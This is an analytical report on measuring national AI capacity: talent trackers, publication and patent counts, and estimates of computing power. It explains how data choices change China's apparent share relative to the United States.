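| Paper databases | Authors in any journal or preprint site covered | Authors in Chinese-language journals | Workplace printed on the paper |
| Online professional profiles | People who publish a career history | People with no profile on an international site | Location of the latest listed job |
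| Patents | Inventors at companies and universities | Engineers whose employers keep their work secret | Granting office, or inventor's address |
| Degree statistics | Graduates in relevant subjects | Chinese students who graduate abroad | Place of study |

How researchers are assigned to countries can matter more than which source is used. The best-known conference count is the Global AI Talent Tracker by MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank in Chicago. It samples researchers with papers accepted by NeurIPS, one of the most selective machine-learning conferences. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* distinguishes researchers' country of origin from the country where they work. In the 2019 sample of 675 authors, China was well ahead of the United States by first degree, 29% to 20%, but far behind by workplace, 11% to 59%.

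A first degree is only a rough guide to origin, because someone who grew up in Shanghai and went to college in Boston counts as American.

MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) repeated the exercise with NeurIPS 2022. The share of researchers working in China had risen to 28%, while the share working in the United States had fallen to 42%. The conference had also grown from 1,428 papers to 2,671. If authors per paper stayed about the same, the number of researchers working in the United States still grew by a third, and the number working in China grew nearly fivefold.

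Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) avoided sampling by collecting the affiliations on every paper accepted for NeurIPS 2025. They identified Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco as the three main hubs. However, they counted authorships rather than people, so a professor with six papers counts six times.

Paper databases cover far more than the leading conferences, but software has trouble telling Chinese authors apart, which can distort a count of researchers even when the count of papers is right.

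Professional profiles are better for following people between employers, including engineers who never publish. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) uses them to map moves between companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. Technology firms held seven of the top ten places in the American network, while Southeast Asia's top ten was split equally between technology and finance. The study has no Chinese network, so its regional contrasts cannot be extended to how Alibaba or Huawei recruit. LinkedIn's measure of AI skills covers only people who use LinkedIn. ThePrint reports that India leads the world on this measure. Indian members list AI skills at three times the global average, but a rate among members does not establish how many skilled people a country has.

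Patent totals are the least suitable substitute for counts of AI researchers. Stanford HAI assigns each patent to the country whose office first granted it. An invention by engineers in Shenzhen counts as American if the US office grants it first, and a German company's invention can count as Chinese. Counting inventors would require their addresses and the same name matching as counting authors.

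Degree statistics measure a country's future supply of AI researchers. According to the White House Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report* (2025), China produces more graduates than the United States in AI-relevant subjects at both bachelor's and doctoral level, and its numbers are growing faster. The report also concludes that the United States still "produces a larger share of top AI researchers". If "produces" refers to where researchers earned their first degrees, this conflicts with the NeurIPS data, which show China already ahead in 2019. It could be true of where they did their doctorates or where they work.

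### The Carnegie follow-up of 100 researchers

The most direct evidence on whether Chinese researchers are leaving the United States comes from a study by Sheehan and Zhuang for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. Of the 675 authors in MacroPolo's 2019 sample, exactly 100 had earned their first degree in China and were working or studying at US institutions that year. Sheehan and Zhuang looked up where each of those 100 was in 2025.

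Of the 100 researchers, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone elsewhere. Among the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were doctoral students or postdocs. If the 100 are treated as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the proportion who stayed is about 79% to 92%. The 87% who stayed is close to the long-run rate of around 90% for Chinese students who take doctorates in the United States, despite visa restrictions, the pandemic and the prosecution of several Chinese-born scientists in the intervening years. Sheehan told KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* that the result was "honestly quite surprising".

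This method has an advantage over Zeki's because it tracks named people, including those who go to China. But a headcount counts every departure equally, and the ten who returned included Yang Zhilin, founder of Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models. Of the ten, two held leadership roles at large technology companies and five became professors at leading Chinese universities.

The design also includes only people who had already moved to the United States by 2019, so it cannot show what happened to those who never left China. In the original sample, there were about 66 Chinese-educated authors at Chinese institutions for every 100 at American ones. The follow-up excluded the authors at Chinese institutions, as well as students who finished their first degree after 2019 and had to choose where to go next.

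The American share of Chinese-educated researchers can fall even if most of those already in the United States stay. For example, if 100 are in the United States and 66 are in China, the United States has 60% of the total. Applying the Carnegie result leaves 87 in the United States and 76 in China. If 150 new researchers then graduate in China, of whom 50 go to the United States and 100 stay, the United States has 137 of 313, or 44%, although only 13 of the original 100 left. Sheehan and Zhuang suspect that something like this is happening, since Chinese-educated authors made up nearly half of the 2022 sample and more of them were staying in China. They note that the 2022 study does not give the proportion who stayed.

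In the Carnegie result, ten of 100 people returned to China in six years, or about 1.7% a year. If 27% of Zeki's American total were educated in China, as in the 2019 sample, and returned at that rate, about 1,000 people would go back each year, about three times the recorded net gain of 312. This is only a rough indication of scale, because it applies a rate from an elite group to a much wider one. Without knowing how Zeki treats moves to and from China, a reader cannot tell whether the United States gained or lost AI researchers in 2025.

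### Conference counts after the 2026 boycott

A conference count assumes that researchers in every country have similar reasons to submit. A dispute in March 2026 weakened that assumption for NeurIPS, after the conference's new handbook stated that US law prevented it from accepting papers from sanctioned institutions. The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026) names Huawei, the chipmaker SMIC, the drone maker DJI and China Telecom in its account of the rule. Caixin Global (2026) reported that senior researchers resigned in protest.

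The China Computer Federation, the main professional body for computer scientists, urged its members not to submit papers to NeurIPS. The China Association for Science and Technology stopped accepting applications to fund attendance, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026) adds that the association would no longer count NeurIPS papers when evaluating researchers. NeurIPS then apologised, saying it had mistakenly linked to a sanctions tool that was much broader than its legal obligations, and restored its earlier policy.

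The correction removed the ban, but it could not by itself restore the Chinese funding or the credit for a paper. If China's share of NeurIPS authors falls in 2026, the cause may be that Chinese teams sent their work to other conferences. Anyone compiling the data can check this by counting authors across several conferences over the same period. A real decline in research should lower China's share at all of them, while a boycott should lower it at NeurIPS and raise it at others.

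Evidence from other conferences suggests that official disapproval has limited effect. The China Computer Federation had downgraded IJCAI, a long-established general AI conference, in its ranking of venues. Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* reported in August that Chinese authors still submitted more papers to IJCAI 2026 than authors from any other country, but visa problems kept many of them from attending. A count based on registrations or badges would miss those authors, even though a count of accepted papers would include them.

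The results of ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, are a poorer test because authors submitted papers for the 2026 conference in autumn 2025, months before the NeurIPS dispute. PulseAugur's *China leads AI conference paper submissions amid US tensions*, a machine-written news summary, nevertheless presents a strong Chinese showing there as a sign that tensions have not deterred participation.

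The ICLR figures also differ. PulseAugur credits mainland China and Hong Kong with over half of accepted papers, while SuanNi, in *Tsinghua Tops ICLR 2026; Chinese Universities Claim Top Five*, credits Chinese institutions with about 40% of posters, the ordinary category of accepted paper. Different ways of counting joint papers could explain the gap. Suppose that of 100 papers, 30 have only Chinese authors, 20 have Chinese and American authors, 30 have only American authors and 20 come from elsewhere. Half of the papers have a Chinese author, but if each joint paper counts once for each country, China gets 50 of 120 credits, or 42%.

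### Putting China back into the ranking

The conference data allows a rough test of the Zeki ranking. For each conference, multiplying Zeki's American total by the ratio of researchers working in China to those working in the United States gives an estimated Chinese total. This assumes that the ratio among conference authors also holds in Zeki's wider group.

| Source of the ratio | China ÷ United States | Implied Chinese headcount | China's place in the ranking |
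|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2019 authors | 11 ÷ 59 = 0.19 | 41,000 | 4th |
| NeurIPS 2022 authors | 28 ÷ 42 = 0.67 | 147,000 | 2nd |
| ICLR 2026 papers | 5,000 ÷ 3,785 = 1.32 | 291,000 | 1st |

The last row is the weakest because it counts papers instead of people and depends on how SuanNi counts joint work. The first row is six years older than the Zeki data it is meant to complete. The middle row is the best match in what it measures, but it too predates the growth in China's conference output since 2022.

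Europe provides a check on the method because Zeki covers it. At NeurIPS 2019, European institutions had 10% of authors to America's 59%, a ratio of 0.17. In Zeki's data, the ten European countries together have about 165,000 people, or 0.75 of the American total. The conference figure may exclude Britain, and without Britain Zeki's ratio falls to 0.59. Either way, the conference ratio would have put Europe's headcount at less than a third of Zeki's figure. Counting authors at selective conferences seems to favour the United States more than Zeki's broader definition does. If the same is true for China, the implied headcounts in the table are too low.

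India would lose second place to China under every ratio except the one from 2019. India stays second only if China has fewer than 50,460 people who meet Zeki's definition, or less than 23% of the American number. Adding China does not change India's narrow lead over Germany or the American lead over every country in the chart.

Whether the United States has more AI talent than any other country remains unsettled. It did in 2022 when leading conference authors were counted by where they worked, but the ICLR figures suggest otherwise, and the European check suggests that a broader definition of talent would help China. A publisher using the Zeki data could safely write that the United States has the most AI authors and inventors of the 21 countries covered, which do not include China.

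The per-capita ranking is much more reliable. Switzerland and Singapore each have about 110 AI authors and inventors per 100,000 inhabitants. China, with 1.4 billion people, would need more than 1.5 million to match them, about five times the highest estimate in the table.

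## Counting publications and patents

All the main counts of AI papers include China, but they give different figures for how much it publishes. Two figures for 2024, both drawn from OpenAlex, put its share of the world's AI papers at 17.8% and 33.1%. Anyone counting papers has to choose where to look for them, which ones to call AI, how to treat papers with no recorded country, and how to divide credit for papers written in several countries. Each choice can exclude Chinese papers or reduce the credit China gets for them. The treatment of papers with no recorded country accounts for most of the gap between the two figures.

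### Choosing where to look

OpenAlex holds little of what Chinese journals publish in Chinese. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond openness*, compared it with the Chinese database Wanfang, where one of them works. They found that OpenAlex includes 734 (37%) of the 1,987 core Chinese-language journals on Peking University Library's list. Wanfang has 6.45 million articles from those 734 journals, while OpenAlex has 1.55 million (24% as many).

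China's library classification puts computing under industrial technology, where OpenAlex covers 34% of the journals and 27% of the articles in those journals. If the missing journals publish about as many articles as the covered ones, OpenAlex holds roughly 9% of the core Chinese-language literature in that field. Coverage is also worse for recent years than for years around 2010. More than 94% of the Chinese articles came to OpenAlex from its predecessor, Microsoft Academic Graph, which closed in 2021, and Zhang and colleagues found no substantial increase since then.

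How much this lowers China's total depends on how much of its AI research appears only in Chinese. Zhang and colleagues cite a Chinese count of about 997,300 articles across the natural sciences in Chinese-language journals in 2023. Chinese researchers published about 728,700 that year in journals covered by the Science Citation Index, a selective and mostly English-language database. The proportion in Chinese is probably lower for AI, because AI researchers publish more at English-language conferences than most natural scientists do.

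Commercial databases also have limits. The US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) bases its chart *AI articles, by selected country* on Scopus, a database owned by the publisher Elsevier. The chart covers selected conference proceedings and peer-reviewed journals, so it leaves out preprints.

### Earlier counts that included Chinese-language papers

In *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China*, Ish, Lohn and Curriden (2019) of the RAND Corporation tested how much Scopus was missing. Their search for "machine learning" in Scopus found 4,365 articles with an author in China, while a search for the equivalent Chinese term in CNKI returned 10,733 results. They took this to suggest rough parity between the English and Chinese literatures, although the CNKI number is about two and a half times as large. Caution is sensible because the CNKI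 number is a raw count of search results, and CNKI also carries theses and conference papers.

CSET included CNKI in its corpus and compared AI paper counts with and without it. The difference could be very large for particular organisations. CSET found that 93% of the AI papers from China's security forces were in Chinese. Two parts of the military that analysts consider central to its AI work, the Strategic Support Force and the Equipment Development Department, had no AI papers outside CNKI between 2010 and 2020.

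Universities with defence links split their AI papers more evenly between CNKI and other sources. In 2018, the "Seven Sons of National Defense", seven universities run by China's industry ministry, published 3,781 AI papers in CNKI and 3,802 outside it. A count without CNKI would have missed about half of their output. CSET's corpus has since lost its CNKI data, so these comparisons are now historical.

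Descriptions of a dataset can lag behind such changes. In November 2025, Our World in Data's *Scholarly publications in artificial intelligence* (2025) described the CSET series as covering "English- and Chinese-language" publications, and the site still used that wording on 17 April 2026. By 30 April, after a data update, its *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) stated that the series covers only articles with an English title or abstract, and that many Chinese journals are missing from the underlying sources. ETO had reported the loss of CNKI by August 2025, so the older description was probably out of date for months.

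### Deciding what counts as AI

Stanford HAI runs a classifier that compares each paper's title and abstract with about 15,000 computer science topics. It applies the classifier only to papers that OpenAlex files under computer science. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* warns that this may miss AI research in other fields. For example, the classifier would miss a Chinese paper on inspecting power lines with image recognition if OpenAlex filed it under electrical engineering, or an American paper on detecting tumours in scans if OpenAlex filed it under medicine. This limit lowers both countries' totals, but its effect on China's share is unclear.

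The comparison also depends on the mix of subfields counted. Murdick and colleagues found that China passed the United States in the most-cited 1% of computer vision papers in 2017 and of robotics papers in 2019, but had not done so in natural language processing by 2019, when their data ended. At that time, a definition of AI would have favoured China if it included a lot of vision research and the United States if it centred on language.

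These choices can reverse a result. CSET's *Studying Tech Competition through Research Output* compared its own counts of papers in the most-cited 10% for 2018–2022 with those of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank. In machine learning, CSET put the United States ahead, whereas ASPI put China ahead. In natural language processing, CSET again found an American lead, while ASPI found the two countries about level. The analyses used different databases, field definitions, rules for joint papers and methods of ranking citations, so no single choice explains the disagreement.

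### The papers with no country

OpenAlex usually takes an author's country from the institution named on the paper, and can otherwise infer it from the author's recent papers. If neither method works, OpenAlex assigns the paper no country. In the AI Index data, the share of papers without a country rose from 20.7% in 2023 to 39.3% in 2024, while China's share fell from 23.2% to 17.8%. The 2025 edition of the Index also reports 23.2% for 2023, and it uses the same database, classifier and counting rule as the edition these figures come from.

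The table shows what happens when the calculation leaves out the papers with no country.

| | All papers, 2023 | All papers, 2024 | Papers with a country, 2023 | Papers with a country, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 23.2% | 17.8% | 29.2% | 29.2% |
| Europe | 15.2% | 11.1% | 19.2% | 18.2% |
| India | 9.2% | 7.6% | 11.6% | 12.4% |
| United States | 9.2% | 7.3% | 11.6% | 12.0% |
| Rest of the world | 22.5% | 17.1% | 28.4% | 28.1% |
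| No country | 20.7% | 39.3% | – | – |

Among papers with a recorded country, China's share is the same in both years, so missing metadata could account for the whole 5.4-point fall. Applying the shares to the annual totals gives about 56,000 Chinese papers in 2023 and 46,000 in 2024. A real decline is hard to believe, because the American, Indian and European counts also fell even though the world total grew by 6%.

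Stanford HAI attributed 84.5% of Chinese AI papers from 2023 to universities, but in its next report the universities' share of 2024 papers was only 54.7%. The government share rose from 7.0% to 25.1%. Research activity could not have shifted that much in one year, so OpenAlex or Stanford HAI must have changed how it records or classifies institutions.

News reports can hide the change between editions. The Next Web covered the 2026 edition but gave China's share of publications as 23.2%, the previous edition's figure, alongside the new edition's 20.6% for citations. Someone who relied on the article would not know that the publication figure had dropped or why.

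The 29.2% assumes that papers with no country have the same mix of origins as the rest. If a fraction u of them is Chinese, then

China's share in 2024 = 17.8% + 39.3% × u

The share is 25.6% at u = 0.2 and 37.4% at u = 0.5. The outer bounds are 17.8% and 57.0%, compared with 23.2% and 43.9% for 2023. Because these ranges overlap, the counts alone do not show whether China's share rose or fell.

There is some reason to think u is high. Zhang and colleagues found that OpenAlex often lacks the authors' institutions for articles in Chinese journals. OpenAlex also labels most Chinese-language articles as English, so some may pass Stanford HAI's English-only filter and then be assigned no country.

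But missing institution data is a general problem. *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications* (2026) reports that OpenAlex sometimes had no affiliation text for an entire paper. *Frontlines and faultlines* (2026) found that 60–64% of OpenAlex records across all subjects had no country in each year from 2000 to 2005. Stanford HAI also lists group authorship as one cause, and this could affect papers from large American companies.

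A modest sample would narrow the range considerably. If a researcher looked up 400 of the papers with no country and found that 140, or 35%, were Chinese, the margin of error for that share would be about 4.7 percentage points. Papers with no country make up only 39.3% of the total, so the margin for China's overall share, 31.5%, would be just 1.8 points.

In 2023, papers without country data made up 20.7% of the total but received only 7.5% of citations. Omitting them therefore distorts a count of all papers much more than a count of influential ones.

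### Full and fractional counting

Stanford HAI and CSET use full counting, in which a paper by authors in several countries counts once for each country. Under fractional counting, the countries share a single credit. If a paper has four American authors, one Chinese and one French, the United States gets 4/6 of a credit and China and France get 1/6 each. Murdick and colleagues left out papers with authors in more than one of China, the United States and the European Union.

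In the earlier example of 100 conference papers, 30 had only Chinese authors and 20 had both Chinese and American ones, which gave China 42% of the credits under full counting. Fractional counting gives China 40% if each joint paper has equal numbers of Chinese and American authors, and 45% if three-quarters of the authors on the joint papers are in China.

The shares in the AI Index add up to 100%, so Stanford HAI must be dividing by the number of credits. The 17.8% is therefore China's share of credits, and the proportion of papers with at least one Chinese author is somewhat higher.

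How internationally co-authored papers are counted probably makes little difference to a count of all AI papers. Murdick and colleagues found that only 4% of AI papers from 2010–2019 had authors in more than one of their three regions. The counting method matters much more for influential papers. According to CSET, joint work between the United States and China accounted for 28% of highly cited American AI papers and about 17% of highly cited Chinese ones in 2021.

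### Why another OpenAlex count gives nearly 36%

*Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) reports that China produced 35.9% of the world's AI papers in 2025, based on OECD data drawn from OpenAlex. Stanford HAI's figure is 17.8%.

| Count | China's share | Difference from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Hung, 2025 (provisional) | 35.9% | – |
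| Hung, 2024 | 33.1% | 2.8 points, from the change of year |
| Stanford HAI, 2024, papers with a country | 29.2% | 3.9 points, from other differences in data or method |
| Stanford HAI, 2024, all papers | 17.8% | 11.5 points, from papers with no country |

Hung's country shares add up to 100%, so papers with no country do not lower them. The counts also differ in their use of fractional counting and their definition of AI. The OECD counts papers that OpenAlex tags as artificial intelligence or machine learning, so it includes work on vision or language only if it also has one of those tags. Stanford HAI counts only publications in English, while Hung describes no language filter.

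Those differences also existed in 2023, when the two counts almost agreed. Hung gives China 29.6% for that year, and Stanford HAI gives it 29.2% of papers with a recorded country. The 3.9-point gap opened in 2024, when the number of papers without a recorded country jumped. It may have opened because country data went missing more often for Chinese papers than for others. If 39% of the papers without a recorded country were Chinese, Stanford HAI's data would also give China about 33%. But the OECD may instead have used a different release of OpenAlex, so this comparison cannot replace checking the papers themselves.

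In Hung's longer trend, China's share rises from 4.9% in 2000 to 28.7% in 2010, falls to 17.0% in 2015 and then doubles by 2025. OpenAlex's coverage of Chinese journals also peaked around 2010, which may explain part of the early rise and fall. Hung finds a turning point in 2012 and links it to the breakthrough in deep learning and to Chinese government strategy, but a change in coverage could also produce a turning point.

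Neither count includes much research published in Chinese. China has 29.2% of the papers assigned to a country. As a rough estimate from the coverage formula, its share would be 34% if the data covered 80% of Chinese AI papers and 45% if it covered half. The Seven Sons figures for 2018 make 50% coverage plausible for some universities. Both estimates are too high if papers in other languages are also missing.

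### Does the most influential Chinese work appear in English?

Someone compiling a comparison might argue that leaving out Chinese-language papers loses little of importance, because Chinese researchers publish their best work in English. Data from the AI Index provide some support for this. Of the 100 most-cited AI papers from 2024, 41 had an author in China and 46 had one in the United States. For papers from 2021, the figures were 33 and 64.

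CSET found that China's share of papers at 13 leading AI conferences rose from 13% in 2010 to 31% in 2019. An English-only count can therefore include a great deal of influential work by researchers in China.

However, the test is partly circular. Stanford HAI says its publication analysis covers English-language work, so a paper in Chinese had little chance of reaching the top 100. OpenAlex also lacks many of the reference lists in Chinese journals, so it misses citations that would show which papers Chinese readers use. The list shows that influential Chinese work appears in English, but not how much appears only in Chinese.

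The country counts in the top 100 also depend on whether Hong Kong is treated as part of China. Stanford HAI lists Hong Kong separately, with 15 papers in 2024, some of which probably have mainland authors as well. If at least six do not, combining the two counts would put China ahead of the United States.

China leads when the count covers a larger group of influential papers. The Emerging Technology Observatory credits China with 33% of highly cited English-language AI articles from 2019–2024, compared with 24% for the United States. About a tenth of all articles count as highly cited. China leads because it publishes more articles, since 13% of its articles are highly cited compared with 16% of American ones.

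It is less clear which country's articles average more citations. The Emerging Technology Observatory gives averages of 22.3 for China and 33.9 for the United States, but Hung reports that China has been ahead since about 2018 or 2019. Both used large collections of papers, so a claim about average quality should specify the collection and the definition of AI.

An English-only count is therefore reasonable for comparing contributions to the AI papers cited most worldwide, but not for measuring how much AI research China produces. It is even less suitable for studying the Chinese military or police, whose AI papers, CSET found, are almost entirely in Chinese.

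### Why patent counts push the other way

China's share is much larger in patent data. Stanford HAI credits China with 74.2% of the AI patents granted in 2024, up from 69.7% in 2023, and the United States with 12.1%. But Chinese patents received only 29.8% of later patents' citations to AI patents granted between 2010 and 2024, while American patents received 51.9%.

Government incentives partly explain the number of Chinese patents. For years, local governments in China paid applicants for filing patents or having them granted. This made it worthwhile to patent minor improvements or to divide one invention among several patents. In 2021, China's patent office ordered an end to payments for applications that year and to payments for granted patents by 2025. Since a patent can take years to grant, the 2024 total still includes applications from the subsidy period. Patents also help companies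 qualify as high-tech enterprises, which pay a lower tax rate.

Many Chinese applicants file only in China. A patent protects an invention only where it is granted, so a company that sells only at home has little reason to pay for translation and foreign fees. Filing abroad suggests that the owner expects the invention to be worth the expense. A count of all grants gives a patent filed only in China the same weight as one that its owner also registered in the United States, Europe and Japan.

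The low share of citations does not prove that Chinese patents are poor. China's 74.2% share of grants is for 2024 alone, while the citations cover patents from 15 years. China's share was much lower early in that period, and the United States still had 42.8% of grants in 2015. Most AI patents receive their first citation after two or three years, so China's many recent grants have had little time to be cited.

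Patents also tend to cite others from the same country, a pattern known as home bias. This can favour the United States if American patents list more references, which is likely because US law requires applicants to disclose relevant earlier inventions they know about. Suppose country A has 100 new patents that each cite 20 earlier ones, and country B has 300 that each cite four. In both countries, 80% of the citations go to domestic patents and the rest to the other country's. Country A's patents then receive 1,840 citations and country B's receive 1,360, even though B has three times as many new patents.

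| | Citations from A's patents | Citations from B's patents | Total received | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 1,600 | 240 | 1,840 | 57.5% |
| Country B | 400 | 960 | 1,360 | 42.5% |

Country B has three-quarters of the new patents but receives fewer than half of the citations, although nothing in the example makes its inventions worse. The pattern of citations between the two countries also resembles the real data. Stanford HAI reports that American filings often cite Chinese patents, while Chinese filings cite American patents much less.

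Comparing patents of the same age removes the problem of recent grants. Ten years after publication, 19% of American AI patents have no citations, compared with 44% of Chinese ones. South Korea's share is 42%, even though it has the most AI patents per person. The American advantage remains, but differences in citation habits may account for some of it.

To compare inventions likely to have commercial value abroad, analysts can count only those with patent applications in at least two countries. If, for example, 10% of Chinese patents and half of American ones met that condition, China's lead in 2024 would shrink from about six to one to about 1.2 to one. The filter would also remove valuable inventions by Chinese companies that serve only their large home market, so publishing both counts is best.

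## Estimating computing power

Papers and patents leave a public record, but a company can install 10,000 AI chips without disclosing it, so estimates of computing power rest on partial evidence for every country. Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power range from just over 5% to 15%. Analysts count data centres, list known clusters, add up chip sales or start from official totals, and each method misses different things in China.

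### Counting data centres

Stanford HAI takes its data-centre counts from Cloudscene, an online directory. The 2025 counts are 5,427 for the United States, 529 for Germany, 523 for the United Kingdom and 449 for China. China ranks fourth, with less than 5% of the total for the 15 countries charted. Stanford HAI cautions that the counts do not account for each facility's size, computing capacity or utilisation. The chapter's opening highlights omit that caution and cite the US count to support the claim that the United States "leads in AI data centers", although the chart counts data centres of all kinds.

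A count of buildings would give Huawei's campus at Horinger, Inner Mongolia, the same weight as one small facility in Frankfurt. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the campus's computing power at 81,000 H100-equivalents, based on satellite images, company disclosures and the chips available to Huawei. All the clusters in the European Union that Pilz and colleagues could list in March 2025 came to about 50,000, though the two figures are dated 20 months apart.

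The largest American sites are bigger still. Horinger has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Adjusting for size would probably move China well past Germany and Britain but leave it far behind the United States.

### Listing known clusters

Pilz and colleagues searched the web and existing lists for AI supercomputers, and two Chinese-language analysts looked for systems in China and Hong Kong. They included a system if, when it began operating, it had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system at the time. The shares of 75% for the United States and 15% for China cover only the systems they found, as of March 2025.

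Chinese announcements often omit the type and number of chips, or give a speed without its precision, meaning how many bits the chip uses for each number. Chips calculate faster at lower precision, so a speed is ambiguous unless the precision is given. Some Chinese computing zones publish a single total for several campuses, and other sources count server racks, which Pilz and colleagues could not easily convert into chips. Outsiders cannot check how they resolved these cases because the public dataset is anonymised. Pilz and colleagues also withhold their search method for China because Chinese websites cited in earlier reports had lost information or begun to serve malware.

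They tested their coverage by comparing the Chinese systems on their list with the market research firm IDC's yearly total for China's computing performance at 16-bit precision.

| End of year | Chinese systems on the list (EFLOPS) | IDC's total for China (EFLOPS) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10.5 | 75 | 14% |
| 2021 | 18.8 | 155 | 12% |
| 2022 | 34.6 | 260 | 13% |
| 2023 | 41.8 | 417 | 10% |
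| 2024 | 146 | 725 | 20% |

Coverage doubled in 2024, so the list exaggerates that year's growth. Chinese performance rose 3.5-fold on the list but only 1.7-fold in IDC's totals.

China's share of the list rose from about 20% at the start of 2019 to about 40% at the start of 2022, before falling to 15%. Pilz and colleagues are unsure whether the rise was real or came from their low coverage. According to the IDC figures, coverage of China slipped slightly in 2021, so better coverage of China cannot have raised its share that year. But Pilz and colleagues found no reliable totals for other countries, and the list may have missed a growing part of American capacity.

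One machine can also change a country's share of a list this small. Pilz and colleagues hesitated over whether to include Sunway OceanLight, a Chinese supercomputer whose processors serve mainly as general-purpose chips. Their figures imply that it supplies about 7 EFLOPS, or roughly a third of China's listed performance at the end of 2021. Leaving it out would cut China's share of the total then from 40% to about 30%.

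Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese cluster data as a lower bound. This is sound for China's absolute capacity but not necessarily for its share, since the list may miss even more of what other countries have. The economists also omit China from a chart of planned capacity to 2030 because they have too little information about its projects.

### China's withdrawal from the Top500

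Older comparisons of national computing power relied on the Top500, a list that ranks supercomputers by their speed at solving linear equations. Entry is voluntary, and Chinese owners stopped submitting systems in 2022. Pilz and colleagues link the withdrawal to American sanctions, which had often followed announcements of new Chinese supercomputers. So a fall in China's Top500 entries since then is not evidence that China has built fewer machines.

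The Top500 list is a weak guide to AI capacity in any country, because its test uses 64-bit arithmetic and AI now runs mostly at 16 bits or fewer. Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku have similar scores on the test, but Eagle is nearly seven times as fast at 8 bits. China's withdrawal from it seems to have done little harm to Pilz and colleagues' list of AI clusters. They added fewer Chinese systems for 2021 and 2022, but the number recovered in 2024 and coverage held up throughout.

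### Adding up chip sales

Chip designers report revenue to investors, so analysts can estimate how many chips each designer sold without knowing where the chips went. The AI Index chart of global capacity uses an Epoch AI dataset of this kind. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman) describes the dataset as tracking shipments by designer and manufacturer. To add different chips together, Epoch AI divides each chip's maximum 8-bit speed by that of the H100. Huawei's Ascend 950DT is about half as fast as an H100 on this measure, so 1,000 of them count as roughly 500 H100-equivalents.

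The conversion to H100-equivalents uses chips' rated speeds, which can understate or overstate what the chips can do in practice. Nvidia's H20, designed to comply with export rules on China, has about a seventh of the H100's speed, but its fast memory makes it comparable to the H100 for some inference work (running a trained model for users). H100-equivalents therefore understate what Chinese companies can do with their H20s. They probably overstate what those companies can do with Huawei's chips, because Epoch AI considers Huawei's software much less mature than Nvidia's.

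In the AI Index, cumulative capacity rises from 6.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 12.6 million in mid-2025 and 17.1 million at the end of 2025. The last figure looks incomplete, because the series grows by 3.9 million in the third quarter of 2025 but only 0.5 million in the fourth. Epoch AI's later ownership data imply a total of about 20 million.

The chart divides these totals by chip designer: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. An Nvidia chip therefore counts toward Nvidia's bar whether it is in Hangzhou or Texas. Stanford HAI describes Huawei's share as "small but growing", which readers could mistake for China's share. The series also begins in 2024 for Huawei but in 2022 for Nvidia and Google, and it has no bar for smaller Chinese designers such as Cambricon.

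### From designers to owners and places

Two newer Epoch AI datasets try to assign the chips to countries, the first by assigning them to owners. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates and the customers' capital spending to divide that half among them. It finds that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

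Chinese companies together held just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and their share had been falling. Google alone held about 25%. The Chinese figure covers Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips bought by customers in mainland China. It omits smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad, so it understates what they can use.

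The second dataset, released in October 2026, uses customs records and estimates of domestic production to work out where chips ended up. By this method, 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China makes itself.

Customs records can also reveal trade that one country fails to record. China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. China's official data is more complete here, and a compiler who avoided Chinese statistics on principle would miss the discrepancy.

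### Converting China's official total

China's official total of 788 EFLOPS for June 2025 measures computing power at 16-bit precision. Tao does not specify which machines the total includes, so anyone who wants to publish it should look for the original announcement and its definitions.

IDC's estimates provide a rough check on the official figure for June 2025. IDC put China's total at 725 EFLOPS at the end of 2024 and projected that it would reach 1,037 at the end of 2025 and 2,782 by 2028. The official figure is slightly below the midpoint of IDC's 2024 and 2025 figures, so it does not look inflated by comparison. However, the official and IDC figures may share sources, which would make their agreement weaker evidence.

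An H100 performs about one petaFLOP/s, a thousandth of an EFLOPS, at 16-bit precision. The conversion is then

788 EFLOPS ÷ 0.001 EFLOPS per H100 = 788,000 H100-equivalents

788,000 ÷ 12.64 million = 6.2%

China's official total is therefore about 6% of the world's chip sales up to the same month, well below China's 15% share of listed clusters. The next table shows the steps from one figure to the other, then adds a further step.

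| China's capacity | Divided by | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| Listed clusters at 16-bit precision, March 2025 | All listed clusters | 15% |
| The same clusters in H100-equivalents | All listed clusters | about 10% |
| Official total, June 2025 | Chips sold by the end of March 2025 | 8% |
| Official total, June 2025 | Chips sold by the end of June 2025 | 6% |
| Official total, at the conversion rate of listed Chinese clusters | Chips sold by the end of June 2025 | under 4% |

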